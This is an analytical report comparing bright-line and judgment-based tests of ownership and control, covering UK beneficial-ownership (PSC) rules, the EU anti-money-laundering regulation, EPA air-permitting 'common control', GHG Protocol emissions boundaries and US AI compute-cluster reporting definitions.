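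A person who also owns shares directly may have to be reported alongside the company. In one of the government's examples, a person holds 20 percent of A directly and the other 80 percent through B and C. A must report the person as holding 75 percent or more, because their direct and indirect shares total 100 percent. A must also report B in the same band. According to the guidance, A may not be able to discover this on its own, so the person has a duty to tell A.

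Private foreign companies generally can't go on the register, because they neither report PSCs in the UK nor have shares traded on qualifying markets. The filer has to identify the people behind them using the look-through rule in paragraph 18 of the schedule. Under this rule, a person "indirectly" holds the shares that a foreign company holds if they have a majority stake in that company. A majority stake normally means more than half the votes. It can also mean being a member with the right to appoint or remove most of the board, controlling most of the votes through an agreement with other members, or having dominant influence.

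Somebody with a majority stake counts as holding everything the foreign company holds. Somebody without one counts as holding nothing through it.

### Three cases

Suppose Alder Ltd is a private UK company with one vote per share. Any holding companies are private companies in Jersey, which is outside the UK, and also have one vote per share. Nobody has special rights, agreements with other shareholders or any other form of control.

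In the simplest case, four people each own exactly 25 percent of Alder directly. None of them has *more than* 25 percent of the shares or votes, and none can appoint most of the board alone. Alder has no PSC and must report that it has none.

In another case, Priya owns 60 percent of a Jersey company that holds 30 percent of Alder, and hundreds of small investors own the rest of Alder. Her economic interest in Alder is 60 percent of 30 percent, or 18 percent. But she has a majority of the votes in the Jersey company, so all of its 30 percent counts as hers. Priya is therefore a PSC, and her band in Alder's entry is 25 to 50 percent.

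Finally, suppose that Tom owns 45 percent of a Jersey company that holds all of Alder, and two other people own 30 and 25 percent of the Jersey company. Tom's economic interest in Alder is 45 percent, but the Jersey company's shares in Alder don't count as his because he doesn't have a majority stake in the Jersey company. The same is true of the other two owners, so Alder reports that it has no PSC, even though the three of them own all of it through the Jersey company.

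These results make sense if the aim is to identify people with voting power. Priya decides how the Jersey company uses its 30 percent of Alder's votes, which is enough to block a special resolution. Tom's two partners can outvote him whenever they agree. The rule is less good at identifying who profits from a company, which was part of the original aim. According to Fortune's *Some Shell Companies Sidestep New UK Transparency Rules* (2016), when David Cameron, then prime minister, announced the plans in 2013, he wanted the public to know "who really benefits financially" from companies. The register doesn't name Tom, although he receives 45 percent of the profits that Alder passes up the chain.

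A longer chain can widen the gap. If Priya owned 51 percent of one Jersey company, which owned 51 percent of another, which held 26 percent of Alder, her economic interest in Alder would be less than 7 percent, but she would still be a PSC.

Tom is absent from the register partly because the holding company is foreign. If it were an ordinary UK company, Alder would have to name it as holding 75 percent or more. The holding company's own entry would then list Tom and the partner with 30 percent, but not the partner with exactly 25. Owners can also use a foreign holding company to avoid the register. If Tom and his partners owned Alder directly in the same proportions, two of them would be PSCs. They could remove both names from Alder's entry by transferring their shares to a Jersey company that they own in those proportions, without making a false statement or changing who gets the profits.

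### The same cases under the new EU rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will replace member states' differing rules with one method. It will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027, according to the Euro Banking Association's *Managing the Transition into AMLR* (2026), a guide for banks.

The regulation changes the share test in three ways. The threshold is "25 % or more", so exactly 25 percent is enough. Rights to profits and to the proceeds of winding up the company also count, so the investor with 1 percent of the nominal value and 90 percent of the profits is an owner. Under Article 52, a person's indirect holding is calculated by multiplying the percentages along each chain of ownership and, if there are several chains, adding the results. In one of the Euro Banking Association's examples, a person owns 10 percent of a company that holds 65 percent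 of the bank's customer, and 65 percent of another company that holds 35 percent of the customer. The person's indirect holding is 6.5 plus 22.75, or 29.25 percent.

Priya is a beneficial owner of Alder, even though multiplying the holdings gives her only 18 percent, which is below the threshold. Article 52 applies "unless Article 54 applies", and Article 54 covers chains that combine control with ownership. Under one branch of Article 54, a person is a beneficial owner of a company if they control another company that directly holds at least 25 percent of it. Owning 50 percent plus one share is one way to have control. Priya meets this test because she controls the Jersey company, which holds 30 percent of Alder.

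| Case | Economic interest in Alder | UK result | Result if Alder were an EU company, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people with exactly 25% each | 25% each | No PSC | All four are owners |
| Priya: 60% of a company that holds 30% | 18% | PSC | Owner, through control of the direct shareholder |
| Tom: 45% of a company that holds 100% | 45% | Not a PSC | Owner, and so are both his partners |

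Tom qualifies by multiplication, since 45 percent of 100 percent is 45 percent. He also qualifies under the other branch of Article 54, which covers anyone with at least 25 percent of a company that controls the filing company. Under that branch, a person with 25 percent of a company that holds 51 percent of Alder would be an EU owner with an economic interest of only about 13 percent, even if somebody else owned the other 75 percent of the holding company and made all its decisions.

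The EU's list of owners will therefore include people with little power as well as people with little money at stake. Names alone could mislead readers, but the regulation also requires companies to report the nature and extent of each person's interest. If the chain contains more than one entity, companies must describe the whole structure, including the share held at each step. An official who can see this description can tell Priya from Tom, which is much harder with the UK's bands and separate entries.

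Until the new rules apply, the answer also depends on the member state. According to the regulation's preamble, some of the differences come from inconsistent ways of calculating indirect ownership. The law firm Deloitte Legal says that under German practice, a person must have more than 50 percent at each level of a structure, and percentages may not be multiplied between levels. Tom would presumably not count in Germany today but would in July 2027. The number of registered owners should therefore rise after that date even if nobody buys shares.

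### What a "no PSC" statement can show

In *Getting the UK's House in Order* (2019), the campaign group Global Witness counted 336,224 companies on the open register that had declared no PSC, or beneficial owner. The report notes that this is legal if no individual owns more than 25 percent of the company. Global Witness didn't establish how many of the declarations were false.

Its earlier study, *The Companies We Keep*, is more useful on that question. Global Witness and volunteers from DataKind UK, a group of data scientists, combined more than 10 million company records, using the register as it stood on 1 March 2018. They found 335,010 "no PSC" statements, or about 8 percent of the companies that had to file. At addresses with more than 100 registered companies, an average of 3 percent of the companies declared no PSC, but at some of these addresses 99 percent did.

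Such clusters are hard to explain by coincidence, since companies that share only an agent's address shouldn't nearly all have scattered shareholders. At a business center in Leeds, 95 percent of 1,157 companies had no PSC, and 761 of those companies had the same director, a man with convictions for fraud and tax evasion. Many were dormant. The Leeds companies deserved an investigation, but they can't be used to estimate the rate of false statements elsewhere, because the researchers picked addresses with unusual numbers.

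In 2017 a property company's incorporation papers stated that it had no PSC, although Jeremy Hunt, then a cabinet minister, and his wife each held more than 25 percent. Hunt's spokesman blamed an error by Hunt's accountant. The same year, three other UK companies, which the Ukrainian bank PrivatBank alleged had received stolen money, stated that they had reason to believe they had no PSC. By mid-March 2018 two of them had named one. The register alone doesn't show whether those two had changed hands or their earlier statements had been wrong.

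A company's "no PSC" statement also affects the entries for companies further down the chain of control. Global Witness found another 46,042 companies whose chains led up to a company that had made such a statement.

Jofre and Knobel's study for Open Ownership and the Tax Justice Network, two groups that campaign for ownership transparency, examined a June 2024 snapshot of the register covering 6.1 million companies and other entities. It found that 1,201,176 had no individual owner on record. Of these, 86,468 named a company instead, and 1,114,708 had no owner record at all. That last group may include companies that lawfully have no PSC, companies that never filed, and mistakes in the data. Its size therefore measures something different from the 2019 figure of 336,224, and comparing the two doesn't show that "no PSC" statements have tripled.

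A Reuters analysis published by Fortune covered companies that gave more reason for suspicion. In 2016 Reuters picked 300 UK shell companies under offshore control and checked them a few weeks after owners' details became part of companies' regular filings. Only 22 had reached a date when they would normally have reported an owner.

| What the 22 companies had done | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed early, before the new rule applied | 12 |
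| Not yet published a statement | 7 |
| Declared no PSC | 2 |
| Named a PSC | 1 |

The sample is small and Reuters chose it because the companies looked opaque, so the proportions don't apply to UK companies in general. Most of the 22 had used timing to avoid naming anyone, which could work only once. Only two relied on a "no PSC" statement. A Companies House spokeswoman gave Reuters the example of four shareholders with 25 percent each and confirmed that the registrar didn't verify such statements.

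By filing a "no PSC" statement, a company claims that nobody meets the conditions. It files a different statement in other situations, such as when it hasn't finished looking or a suspected PSC won't reply. A "no PSC" statement doesn't mean that ownership is widely spread. Global Witness associates lawful statements with companies that have five or more shareholders, but the number of shareholders isn't the test. A company with fifty shareholders has a PSC if one of them owns 60 percent, and Alder has none when its only shareholder is Tom's Jersey company.

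The EU will require more from a company that reports no owner. Under Article 63 of its regulation, the company must explain why it couldn't identify one and give the details of its senior managers, though this doesn't make them its owners. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation on formats for submitting beneficial ownership information* (2025) would require companies to file either a chart of the ownership structure or proof that ownership is dispersed. This evidence would let an official distinguish the company with fifty small shareholders from the company in Jersey. A chart would be more useful than a manager's name, which gives little information about who owns the shares, so the UK probably loses little by not requiring companies to name a manager.

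### Whether a lower threshold would help

Many critics of the 25 percent test want a lower threshold. UK ministers can change the percentage through regulations, with Parliament's approval. The European Commission must assess by 10 July 2029 whether types of company with a high risk of money laundering need a lower threshold. That threshold would normally be 15 percent at most, and always below 25 percent.

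A lower threshold would capture more people with substantial minority holdings. At most three people can each separately own more than 25 percent of a company, but nine can each own more than 10 percent. At a 10 percent threshold, four equal shareholders would all appear, as would a family of five with 20 percent each. Investigators may want to find an investor with 15 percent of a company that wins government contracts, especially if the investor is a politician or is under sanctions.

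Most companies, though, probably have nobody to add. Jofre and Knobel looked at 3.1 million people who hold more than one kind of interest in a single company, such as shares and votes.

| Band reported for both shares and votes | People | Share of the 3.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 1,172,544 | 38% |
| 50–75% | 129,737 | 4% |
| 75–100% | 1,755,427 | 57% |

An owner in the top band leaves at most 25 percent for everybody else, and a sole owner usually leaves nothing. Many people in the lowest band are probably half-owners, because when a company has exactly two owners with the same kinds of interest, both usually report 25 to 50 percent, as two half-owners would. A company with a sole owner or two half-owners would not gain a PSC if the threshold fell to 10 percent.

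The data don't allow a precise estimate, because the bands group half-owners with people who hold 26 percent, and the table leaves out companies with no PSC, which a lower threshold would affect most. A better estimate would need machine-readable versions of the shareholder lists that companies already keep. Jofre and Knobel recommend combining such data with the PSC register, though their purpose is to help people trace chains of ownership.

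A lower threshold would create more work mainly for companies with many medium-sized shareholders. A company with ten equal owners now files one statement that it has no PSC. If the threshold were "more than 5 percent", it would have to collect and confirm ten people's details, and report any change within 14 days of confirming it. Each of the ten would have to verify their identity, and could commit a crime by ignoring a request for information. The Euro Banking Association expects the new EU rules to significantly increase the number of owners that banks must record. That forecast covers banks and a whole package of changes, so it doesn't measure the effect of a lower percentage on UK companies, but it does suggest that the work grows with the number of names. Many of the extra names would belong to passive investors, and a reader would have to sort through them to find who runs the company.

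A more serious objection is that a lower percentage would still not identify Tom. Under the UK's look-through rule he holds none of Alder's shares, so he falls below any threshold. Even if he had one partner instead of two, and each owned half of the Jersey company, neither would have a majority, and Alder would have no PSC whether the threshold was 25 percent or 1 percent. Of the three cases, lowering the UK threshold would change the result only for the one with four equal shareholders.

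Multiplying ownership percentages along chains, as the EU will, would put both half-owners on the register without changing the 25 percent threshold. UK ministers may already be able to do something similar. Their power to replace percentages doesn't obviously cover the look-through rule, which refers to a "majority" rather than a figure. But the same paragraph of the schedule lets them add conditions for "more complex structures" that give people a broadly similar level of control. There is a good case that this covers someone who owns half of a sole shareholder, but a weaker case for someone who owns 30 percent, so covering everyone the EU covers might need a new Act. If the government can make only one change, multiplying along chains would be more useful than lowering the threshold.

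### Splitting shares among relatives and associates

A lower threshold makes it harder, but not impossible, to divide a company into stakes too small to register. If only stakes above *t* percent must be registered, hiding the ownership of a whole company takes at least 100/*t* people, rounded up. Hiding a majority stake takes fewer. The numbers below include the person who wants to hide.

| Register people with more than | People needed to hide the whole company | People needed to hide just over half |
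|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 3 |
| 15% | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 |
| 5% | 20 | 11 |
| 1% | 100 | 51 |

This is an obstacle to fraud, because fifty accomplices are harder to find and trust than two. Using extra companies in place of accomplices doesn't work. If one person has a majority stake in ten Jersey companies that each own 10 percent of Alder, all ten holdings count as that person's.

In principle, the law already covers most ways of splitting shares to stay under the threshold. If a mother gives 20 percent of a company to each of four children but keeps the right to decide how they vote, all those votes count as hers. If the family has a standing agreement to vote together, each member counts as holding all of the family's shares. Both rules depend on facts that don't appear in any share register, and a family that votes together out of loyalty may honestly believe it has no agreement.

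The EU has the same difficulty. Article 53 of its regulation lists family relationships among the possible means of control, but doesn't treat every family as one owner. The Euro Banking Association applies it to a family of five who each own 20 percent. Their relationship can make them owners through control if they might work together, but the company has no beneficial owner if there is evidence that they act independently. The regulation's definition of family members covers spouses, partners, parents, children and children's spouses, but includes siblings only for people in certain high public offices. Two brothers or two old friends could still count as owners if they had an informal agreement, but someone would have to discover it.

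Treating all relatives as one owner would remove the need for proof, but it would also register siblings who haven't spoken for years and would still miss the friends. A threshold of zero would list every shareholder by name, however finely a family divided its shares. An investigator could then see the five surnames together, but would still have to find out whether one person was deciding for the rest.

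## Control without a shareholding

A person can control a company while owning almost none of it. For example, a founder may have sold nearly every share and still decide how the new owners vote. Lowering the ownership threshold wouldn't put that founder on a register, so drafters add tests based on who makes the decisions. Applying these tests requires judging what happens in private, and honest people can reach different conclusions from the same facts.

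### "Significant influence or control" in the UK

The fourth of the five conditions for being a person with significant control (PSC) is "significant influence or control" over a company. UK law requires anyone interpreting that phrase to take account of official guidance. The UK Government put a new draft of the guidance before Parliament in January 2026, and neither house rejected it within the 40 days allowed. The final version came out on 4 March 2026 and is now in force, replacing the 2016 guidance.

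The UK Government treats significant influence and control as alternatives. A person who can direct a company's activities has control, and a person who can ensure that it generally does what they want has significant influence. Neither person has to be seeking financial gain.

A right counts even if its holder never uses it. Examples include the right to adopt the business plan or replace the chief executive without consulting anyone. A right to veto the business plan or the appointment of most of the board can also count.

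Vetoes that protect a minority shareholder usually don't count as control. An investor with 20 percent of a company may be able to block changes to its constitution, or new shares that would dilute the investor's stake, without becoming a PSC. Vetoes over borrowing are harder to classify. A veto over any new loan counts, but a minority investor's veto over loans above an agreed limit probably doesn't. If the limit is £1 million and the company never borrows more than £200,000, the veto clearly just protects the investor. If the limit is £1,000, the investor in practice decides on every loan but can claim the same exception. A regulator could answer that such a low limit has little to do with protecting a minority, and the dispute would then be about the clause's purpose.

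People can also meet the condition without any formal rights. A founder meets it if the majority shareholders always or almost always follow the founder's voting recommendations. So does an outsider who regularly directs a significant part of the board. A director can meet it by owning patents that the business depends on and using them to sway its decisions. Companies have to consider all of a person's relationships with the business together, since several weak ones can add up to significant influence.

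This could cover Tom, whom the look-through rule left out although he owned 45 percent of the Jersey company that held all of Alder Ltd. If his two partners always let him decide how the Jersey company votes, he probably exercises significant influence over Alder, and Alder would have to name him. If they often outvote him, he stays off the register.

To keep the condition from applying too widely, the government lists roles that don't meet it by themselves. They include lawyers, accountants and other professional advisers, suppliers, customers, lenders, regulators, liquidators and directors, even a sole director. The exception doesn't cover someone whose role differs materially from the usual one, or who has several other ways to influence the company. A private lender on ordinary terms therefore stays off the register, but one who also picks the finance director and approves each week's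 payments may have to go on it. There is no numerical threshold between these cases, and two careful companies could classify the same lender differently.

### Why outsiders can rarely prove who decides

From 2018 to December 2025, the public entry for the UK company Lemixton Solutions looked complete. According to Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register*, the company had £100 of share capital, and one woman was its founder, sole director, sole shareholder and sole person with significant control (PSC). Journalists were investigating Uzbek state contracts worth millions of dollars that seemed to be missing from its accounts.

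When they contacted the director, a corporate services agency that her son runs replied on her behalf. The agency said it had asked her to act as a nominee for a client, and that she had given the client a general power of attorney over the company's affairs. It called her registration as the PSC an error and said that neither it nor she had known about the contracts. She resigned at once. Lemixton later filed a document, backdated to 2018, indicating that a trust owned the company, but it is still unclear who ultimately benefits.

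An investigator would need the power of attorney, the terms of the trust and the client's instructions to establish who controlled Lemixton, and none of these is public. The trustee had control if it had full discretion over the shares, but if it followed the client's instructions, the client was probably a PSC as well. The company could have filed the same papers in either case.

Finance Uncovered also describes New Life Global Networks, a UK partnership that belonged to two nominee companies in the Marshall Islands. The partnership named as its PSC a man in Georgia who, reporters found, had worked as a driver for a fertility clinic's customers. When he met a reporter, he said he did control the partnership, but he later withdrew an offer to answer questions about it. Less than a week after that meeting, the partnership reported that he was no longer its PSC. The entry may have been false,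 or he may have controlled the partnership and given up the role once reporters took an interest.

Journalists chose both firms because they already looked suspicious, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that the UK's new identity checks won't solve it, because both of the named people were real and the doubt was about whether they made the decisions.

### The Meadowbrook letter and "common control"

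US air permitting has a similar difficulty with neighboring firms. The strictest permit rules apply only to large sources of pollution, so firms care whether regulators count two plants as one source. Regulators do so if the plants belong to the same major industrial group, are on contiguous or adjacent land, and are under common control. Suppose the strict rules start at 100 tons of a pollutant a year, a landfill emits 70 tons and the gas plant next door emits 60. The strict rules apply only if regulators count the two as one source, which emits 130 tons.

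No federal rule defines "common control". For years EPA weighed many factors, including shared staff, equipment and pollution controls, and whether one plant depended on the other. In some cases it found common control only because two firms could influence each other's output. EPA's findings were hard to predict, and disputes over them were slow to settle. For example, EPA decided that a landfill in Ocean County, New Jersey, and the plant that turned its gas into energy were under common control. The energy plant's permit expired in 2004, and the landfill company's challenge to EPA's finding was still before a federal appeals court in 2011, according to Midpage's *Ocean County Landfill Corp. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2011).

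In April 2018 EPA replaced this approach in a letter to Pennsylvania's regulators. A company called Meadowbrook Energy planned to buy gas from the Keystone landfill, clean it in a plant next door and sell it as pipeline gas. The land and industrial group requirements were both met, so only control was in doubt. EPA (2018) admitted that its own precedents could support either answer. It therefore adopted a narrower test with two parts:

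1. One firm must have the power to dictate the other's decisions, leaving it no real choice. Influence isn't enough, even if it comes from a contract to buy everything the other firm produces.
2. Those decisions must affect whether air permitting requirements apply to the other firm, or whether it complies with them. Providing the guards for a neighbor's plant wouldn't count.

Meadowbrook could refuse the landfill's gas, which the landfill would then have to burn in its own flares. EPA conceded that this power was arguably a form of control. But the flares could destroy all the gas, and only the landfill operated them, so Meadowbrook couldn't make the landfill break the rules. The landfill supplied much of Meadowbrook's raw material but didn't decide how Meadowbrook's plant ran. EPA concluded that Pennsylvania could treat them as two sources. The answer might have been different if the landfill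 had had no flares, because a refusal by Meadowbrook could then have put the landfill in breach.

EPA made the change because its old approach could produce inconsistent, impractical and unfair results. If the two independent firms counted as one source, a landfill official would have to certify, at the risk of criminal liability, that Meadowbrook was obeying rules the landfill couldn't enforce. EPA also warned firms not to use the new test to split a plant artificially. The law firm Akin Gump's *EPA Modifies Source Determination Test* (2018) described the result as allowing the two plants to "escape regulation". That overstates the change, because the landfill already had an operating permit and would keep it.

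The new test was less clear than EPA had hoped. Less than three months after the letter, Wisconsin's regulators applied the test to a landfill in Janesville and the Ameresco power station on its land. Ameresco treated the landfill's gas before burning it, and the landfill was about to become subject to rules on monitoring that treatment. They reasoned that Ameresco's actions could therefore determine whether the landfill complied, so the landfill and the power station were one source.

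EPA (2018) agreed that Ameresco controlled the gas treatment, but not that this made the two firms a single source. Its regulation distinguishes control over an activity from control over another firm. EPA explained that if two manufacturers share a wastewater plant and run everything else separately, the shared plant doesn't make them a single source. The same reasoning allowed Wisconsin to treat the landfill and the power station as separate sources. The distinction is sensible, but Wisconsin had missed it despite reading the first letter carefully.

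The Meadowbrook test is still federal guidance. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, a web page last updated on 1 October 2026, lists both letters among its permitting documents. The letters don't bind the states, which issue most permits and decide questions of control themselves. WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers, also warns that plaintiffs may challenge in court a decision to count a data center and its power plant separately, particularly if the two share a site or depend on each other economically.

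### One joint venture, three ways to count it

Companies that report their total emissions have to decide which of their partly owned plants to include. Most follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards from a partnership of businesses, governments and nonprofit groups. More than 40 jurisdictions have adopted, or plan to adopt, a financial disclosure standard that relies on it, according to GHG Protocol's *Standard Development Plan* (2026). The latest published edition of its corporate standard dates from 2004 and lets a company choose among three approaches:

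- **Equity share:** the company counts emissions in proportion to its ownership of each operation.
- **Financial control:** it counts all the emissions of any operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct for economic benefit, and none from the rest.
- **Operational control:** it counts all the emissions of any operation where it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies, and none from the rest.

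Suppose a joint venture emits 100,000 tonnes a year. Company A owns 40 percent and operates the plant. Company B owns 60 percent and has financial control. The table shows the total that the two companies report as their own direct emissions, with each company's figure in brackets.

| | B uses equity share (60,000) | B uses financial control (100,000) | B uses operational control (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
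| **A uses equity share (40,000)** | 100,000 | 140,000 | 40,000 |
| **A uses financial control (0)** | 60,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| **A uses operational control (100,000)** | 160,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

The sum of the two companies' figures is right if both use the same approach. If they don't, it can be anything from zero to double the true figure. Both reports would still follow the standard, so an auditor who checked each company separately would find nothing wrong.

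The nine totals average exactly 100,000 tonnes, so the errors might largely cancel out across many such ventures if companies chose their approach at random. But a company that wants to look clean has a reason to choose the approach that gives it the lowest figure. If both companies do that here, A chooses financial control and B operational control, and neither counts the emissions. But a company must use the same approach for all its operations, so a choice that removes one plant from its total may add another.

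Only 2 percent of the companies that published emissions through the disclosure platform CDP in 2023 used equity share, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025). Most of the others used one of the two kinds of control, which produce the figures of zero and 200,000.

### How the GHG Protocol may change

A working group has been revising the GHG Protocol standard since 2024. The group's draft would drop equity share and recommend financial control, which would cover whatever a company consolidates in its financial statements. Where this gives an incomplete picture, under the draft a company should also report emissions from operations it runs but doesn't financially control, separately from its main total.

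If both partners followed these recommendations, B would report 100,000 tonnes, and A would report none in its main total and 100,000 separately. The main totals would then add up to the correct 100,000. But companies could still choose operational control instead, so combined totals of zero and 200,000 would remain possible.

Even if every company used the recommended approach, it wouldn't fix every case. Suppose A and B each owned half of the venture and neither consolidated it in its accounts. Under the draft, both companies would leave its emissions out of their direct totals. Each would normally report 50,000 tonnes under scope 3, the category for indirect emissions, which includes investments. The draft would make scope 3 reporting mandatory, though companies could leave out up to 5 percent. The emissions would therefore still appear, but in a part of the report that attracts less scrutiny.

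The draft would also redefine operational control, replacing "full authority" with "power or practical ability" to direct an operation's policies or daily activities, regardless of who legally owns it. If several firms share that power, the one with the most would count as the operator. EPA moved the other way in the Meadowbrook letter, shifting its test for control from influence toward the power to dictate. The difference makes sense, because a permit holder can be punished for a neighbor's violation, whereas a company that reports a plant it only partly controls mostly risks publishing a figure that reflects badly on it.

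Members of the working group disagreed about how much judgment to allow. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a July vote on recommending the separate figure if it "enables" a fair representation of a company's emissions. Of 41 members, 22 fully supported the wording, 7 wanted minor edits, 7 opposed it and 5 abstained. One member preferred an earlier version, which recommended the figure only when financial control failed to give a fair picture, because auditors could check that condition more objectively.

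Members were further divided over leased equipment. Of 42 members, 13 wanted to follow the balance sheet, 9 preferred to look at who has the right to use the equipment, 12 would let the answer depend on the company's approach to control, and 8 abstained. Accounting rules can leave short leases off the balance sheet. Under the balance-sheet option, a company could therefore lower its reported direct emissions by selling its boilers and renting similar ones for short periods, even if it burned the same amount of fuel.

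These votes were only indicative. In July 2026 GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would merge its corporate standards with that of the International Organization for Standardization. Public consultation, once due in mid-2026, is now planned for the second quarter of 2027. Energy Advice Hub's *GHG Protocol and ISO move closer to a unified carbon accounting standard* gives the end of 2028 as the expected date for the final text, a year later than the earlier plan. Until then, companies can keep using any of the three approaches.

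### Bright lines and judgment

A bright-line test, such as "more than 25 percent of the shares", uses a fixed measure, while a judgment-based test, such as "significant influence", requires somebody to weigh the circumstances.

| | Bright-line test | Judgment-based test |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High once the facts are known | Low in mixed cases, though published decisions help |
| Verifiability | Good if the share records are honest | Poor without access to contracts and messages |
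| Ease of avoidance | Owners can rearrange their shares to stay below the line | Rearranging shares doesn't help, but concealing influence does |

Bright-line tests are more predictable. Anyone who knows the shareholdings can work out that Priya, with her 18 percent interest in Alder, is a PSC and that Tom is not, however odd that looks. Wisconsin's regulators could not calculate the answer this way, even though they had the relevant facts and a recent explanation of the test.

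A share test is easier to verify than a judgment-based test, but by less than it seems. Lemixton's register entry appeared to satisfy the share test because the director held all the shares. If she held them for the client, the law treated them as the client's, and an outsider couldn't have discovered that by counting shares. A fixed threshold makes the calculation easy to check but doesn't help if the shareholding it starts from is false. A judgment-based test is harder to check even when everyone is honest, because it may depend on how often shareholders followed somebody's advice.

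The best argument for a test of control that relies on judgment is that it is harder to avoid legally than a shareholding threshold. Four friends can avoid the threshold by each holding exactly 25 percent of a company, but if one of them really makes the decisions, that friend is still a person with significant control (PSC). To avoid being a PSC, the friend has to stop making the decisions, conceal that they make them, or claim an exception. Concealment is often easy, but unlike rearranging shares it is illegal, so an investigator has something to prove.

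There is therefore a good case for using both tests, with the numerical one first. Most filers could settle their position with simple arithmetic, and only the rest would need to consider influence. The UK already works this way. The entry should state which test the person met, so that readers can separate majority owners from people who have control without a shareholding.

A registry could also reduce the need for judgment by asking for facts instead of conclusions. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a contractor "controls" a plant, but they are less likely to disagree about whether it can shut the plant down without the owner's consent. EU emissions law relies partly on such facts to identify an operator. An official who can demand the contracts could check the answers, though the public still couldn't.

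Using both tests brings back the double counting in the joint venture, because a plant's owner and its operator can be different firms that both qualify. The registry then needs to set a rule for which firm's entry includes the total, and record the other firm's role beside it. The GHG Protocol's working group has moved partway toward this. In July, 31 of 38 members backed a recommendation that companies departing from the preferred approach publish a comparison of what they control financially and what they control operationally. A's comparison would show readers that A ran a plant it didn't financially control, so they would know to look for the same 100,000 tonnes in B's report.

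## Defining a cluster: chips, networks and computing capacity

The US government has twice drafted a definition of the AI clusters that companies would have to report. Both drafts describe a group of machines joined by a fast network, with a threshold of 10^20 operations a second. Neither draft makes clear whether 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that threshold, because the answer depends on how many digits the chips use for each number.

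### Two US definitions

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to make anyone who held a large computing cluster report the cluster's location and total computing power. The order set interim conditions for what counted as a cluster until the department wrote its own (Federal Register, 2023). On 11 September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed new conditions (Federal Register, 2024).

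| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | No condition |
| Network | "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" | "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" |
| Capacity | "theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10^20" operations per second | "theoretical maximum greater than 10^20" operations per second |
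| Purpose and method | "for training AI" | "for AI training, without sparsity" |
| Who reports | Those that "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster | Those "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one |

BIS dropped the requirement that the machines share a data center, which widens the definition because machines in different cities can now form one cluster. Raising the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) narrows it. BIS gave no reason for either change in its notice. The notice also contains two versions of the new definition. The draft regulation refers to "data center networking", while the request for comments refers only to "networking". The difference matters for cables between cities.

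The change from "possess" to "coming into possession" caused more immediate trouble. A company that bought its chips in 2023 and has added none since possesses a cluster but isn't acquiring one. But elsewhere in the notice, BIS wrote that companies would keep filing for as long as they met the requirements. The trade association CCIA (2024) told BIS that the reporting duties for a cluster already reported and still running were unclear, and another, SIIA (2024), asked whether clusters in continuous use needed ongoing reports.

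President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. BIS had used the order to send AI developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, but doesn't appear to have finalized the proposed rule. The two definitions are still useful as drafts, since anyone who writes a compute registry will probably start from them.

### Which machines belong together

Two machines are "transitively connected" if fast links join them, directly or through other machines. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. A filer could apply the definition in four steps.

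1. List the machines and the capacity of each.
2. Draw a line between any two machines whose link is faster than the cutoff.
3. Put machines in the same group if a path of lines joins them.
4. Add up the capacity in each group and compare the total with 10^20.

If machine *i* has capacity *c_i*, the holder must report a group *K* when the sum of *c_i* over all machines in *K* exceeds 10^20. Raising the cutoff for drawing a line between two machines only removes lines, so it can split a group but never join two.

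Suppose a data center has three computer halls, each with a capacity of 4 × 10^19, like the three buildings of size 4. A 400 Gbit/s link joins the first hall to the second, and a 200 Gbit/s link joins the second to the third. If the cutoff is 100 Gbit/s, the halls form one group of 12 × 10^19, which the owner must report. If the cutoff is 300 Gbit/s, they form groups of 8 × 10^19 and 4 × 10^19, and the owner doesn't have to report either.

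The definitions don't specify what the speed refers to. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s network ports fails the 300 Gbit/s test if speed is measured per port, but passes if the ports are added together, for a total of 1,600 Gbit/s. BIS may have chosen 300 to separate older networks from newer ones, since 200 and 400 Gbit/s are both standard speeds. That would make sense only if BIS meant the speed of a single port.

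A transitive rule can also connect too much. Large cloud companies run their own fiber between data centers, and a single fast enough link merges two groups. If "networking" includes those cables, all of one company's data centers on a continent could count as a single cluster. The phrase "data center networking" probably excludes that result, but BIS didn't define it.

### How many chips reach the threshold

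The order set a separate threshold for AI models of 10^26 operations used in training. A cluster exactly at the capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full speed, performs that many operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. If its chips achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed, it needs 29 days. At that rate, a cluster half the size could do the same work in two months without being large enough to report, although the developer would still have to report the model.

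To convert the threshold into a number of chips, a filer needs the manufacturer's rated speed for one chip. NVIDIA's data sheet rates the faster version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The chip processes 8-bit numbers faster because they have fewer digits, which also makes them less precise. But both ratings assume sparsity, a technique that saves work by skipping some of the zeros. The speeds without sparsity are half as high, according to a footnote in an earlier data sheet from NVIDIA (2024).

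Dividing 10^20 by these speeds gives the number of H100s that reach the threshold.

| Number format | Sparsity | Trillion operations per second per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | Without | 989.5 | 101,000 |
| 16-bit | With | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit | Without | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit | With | 3,958 | 25,300 |

Chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Manufacturers count this as two operations, but the 2023 order didn't say whether filers should count it as one or two. A filer who counted it as one would need 202,000 H100s at 16 bits to reach the threshold. Honest filers could therefore have put the threshold anywhere from about 25,000 to 202,000 H100s.

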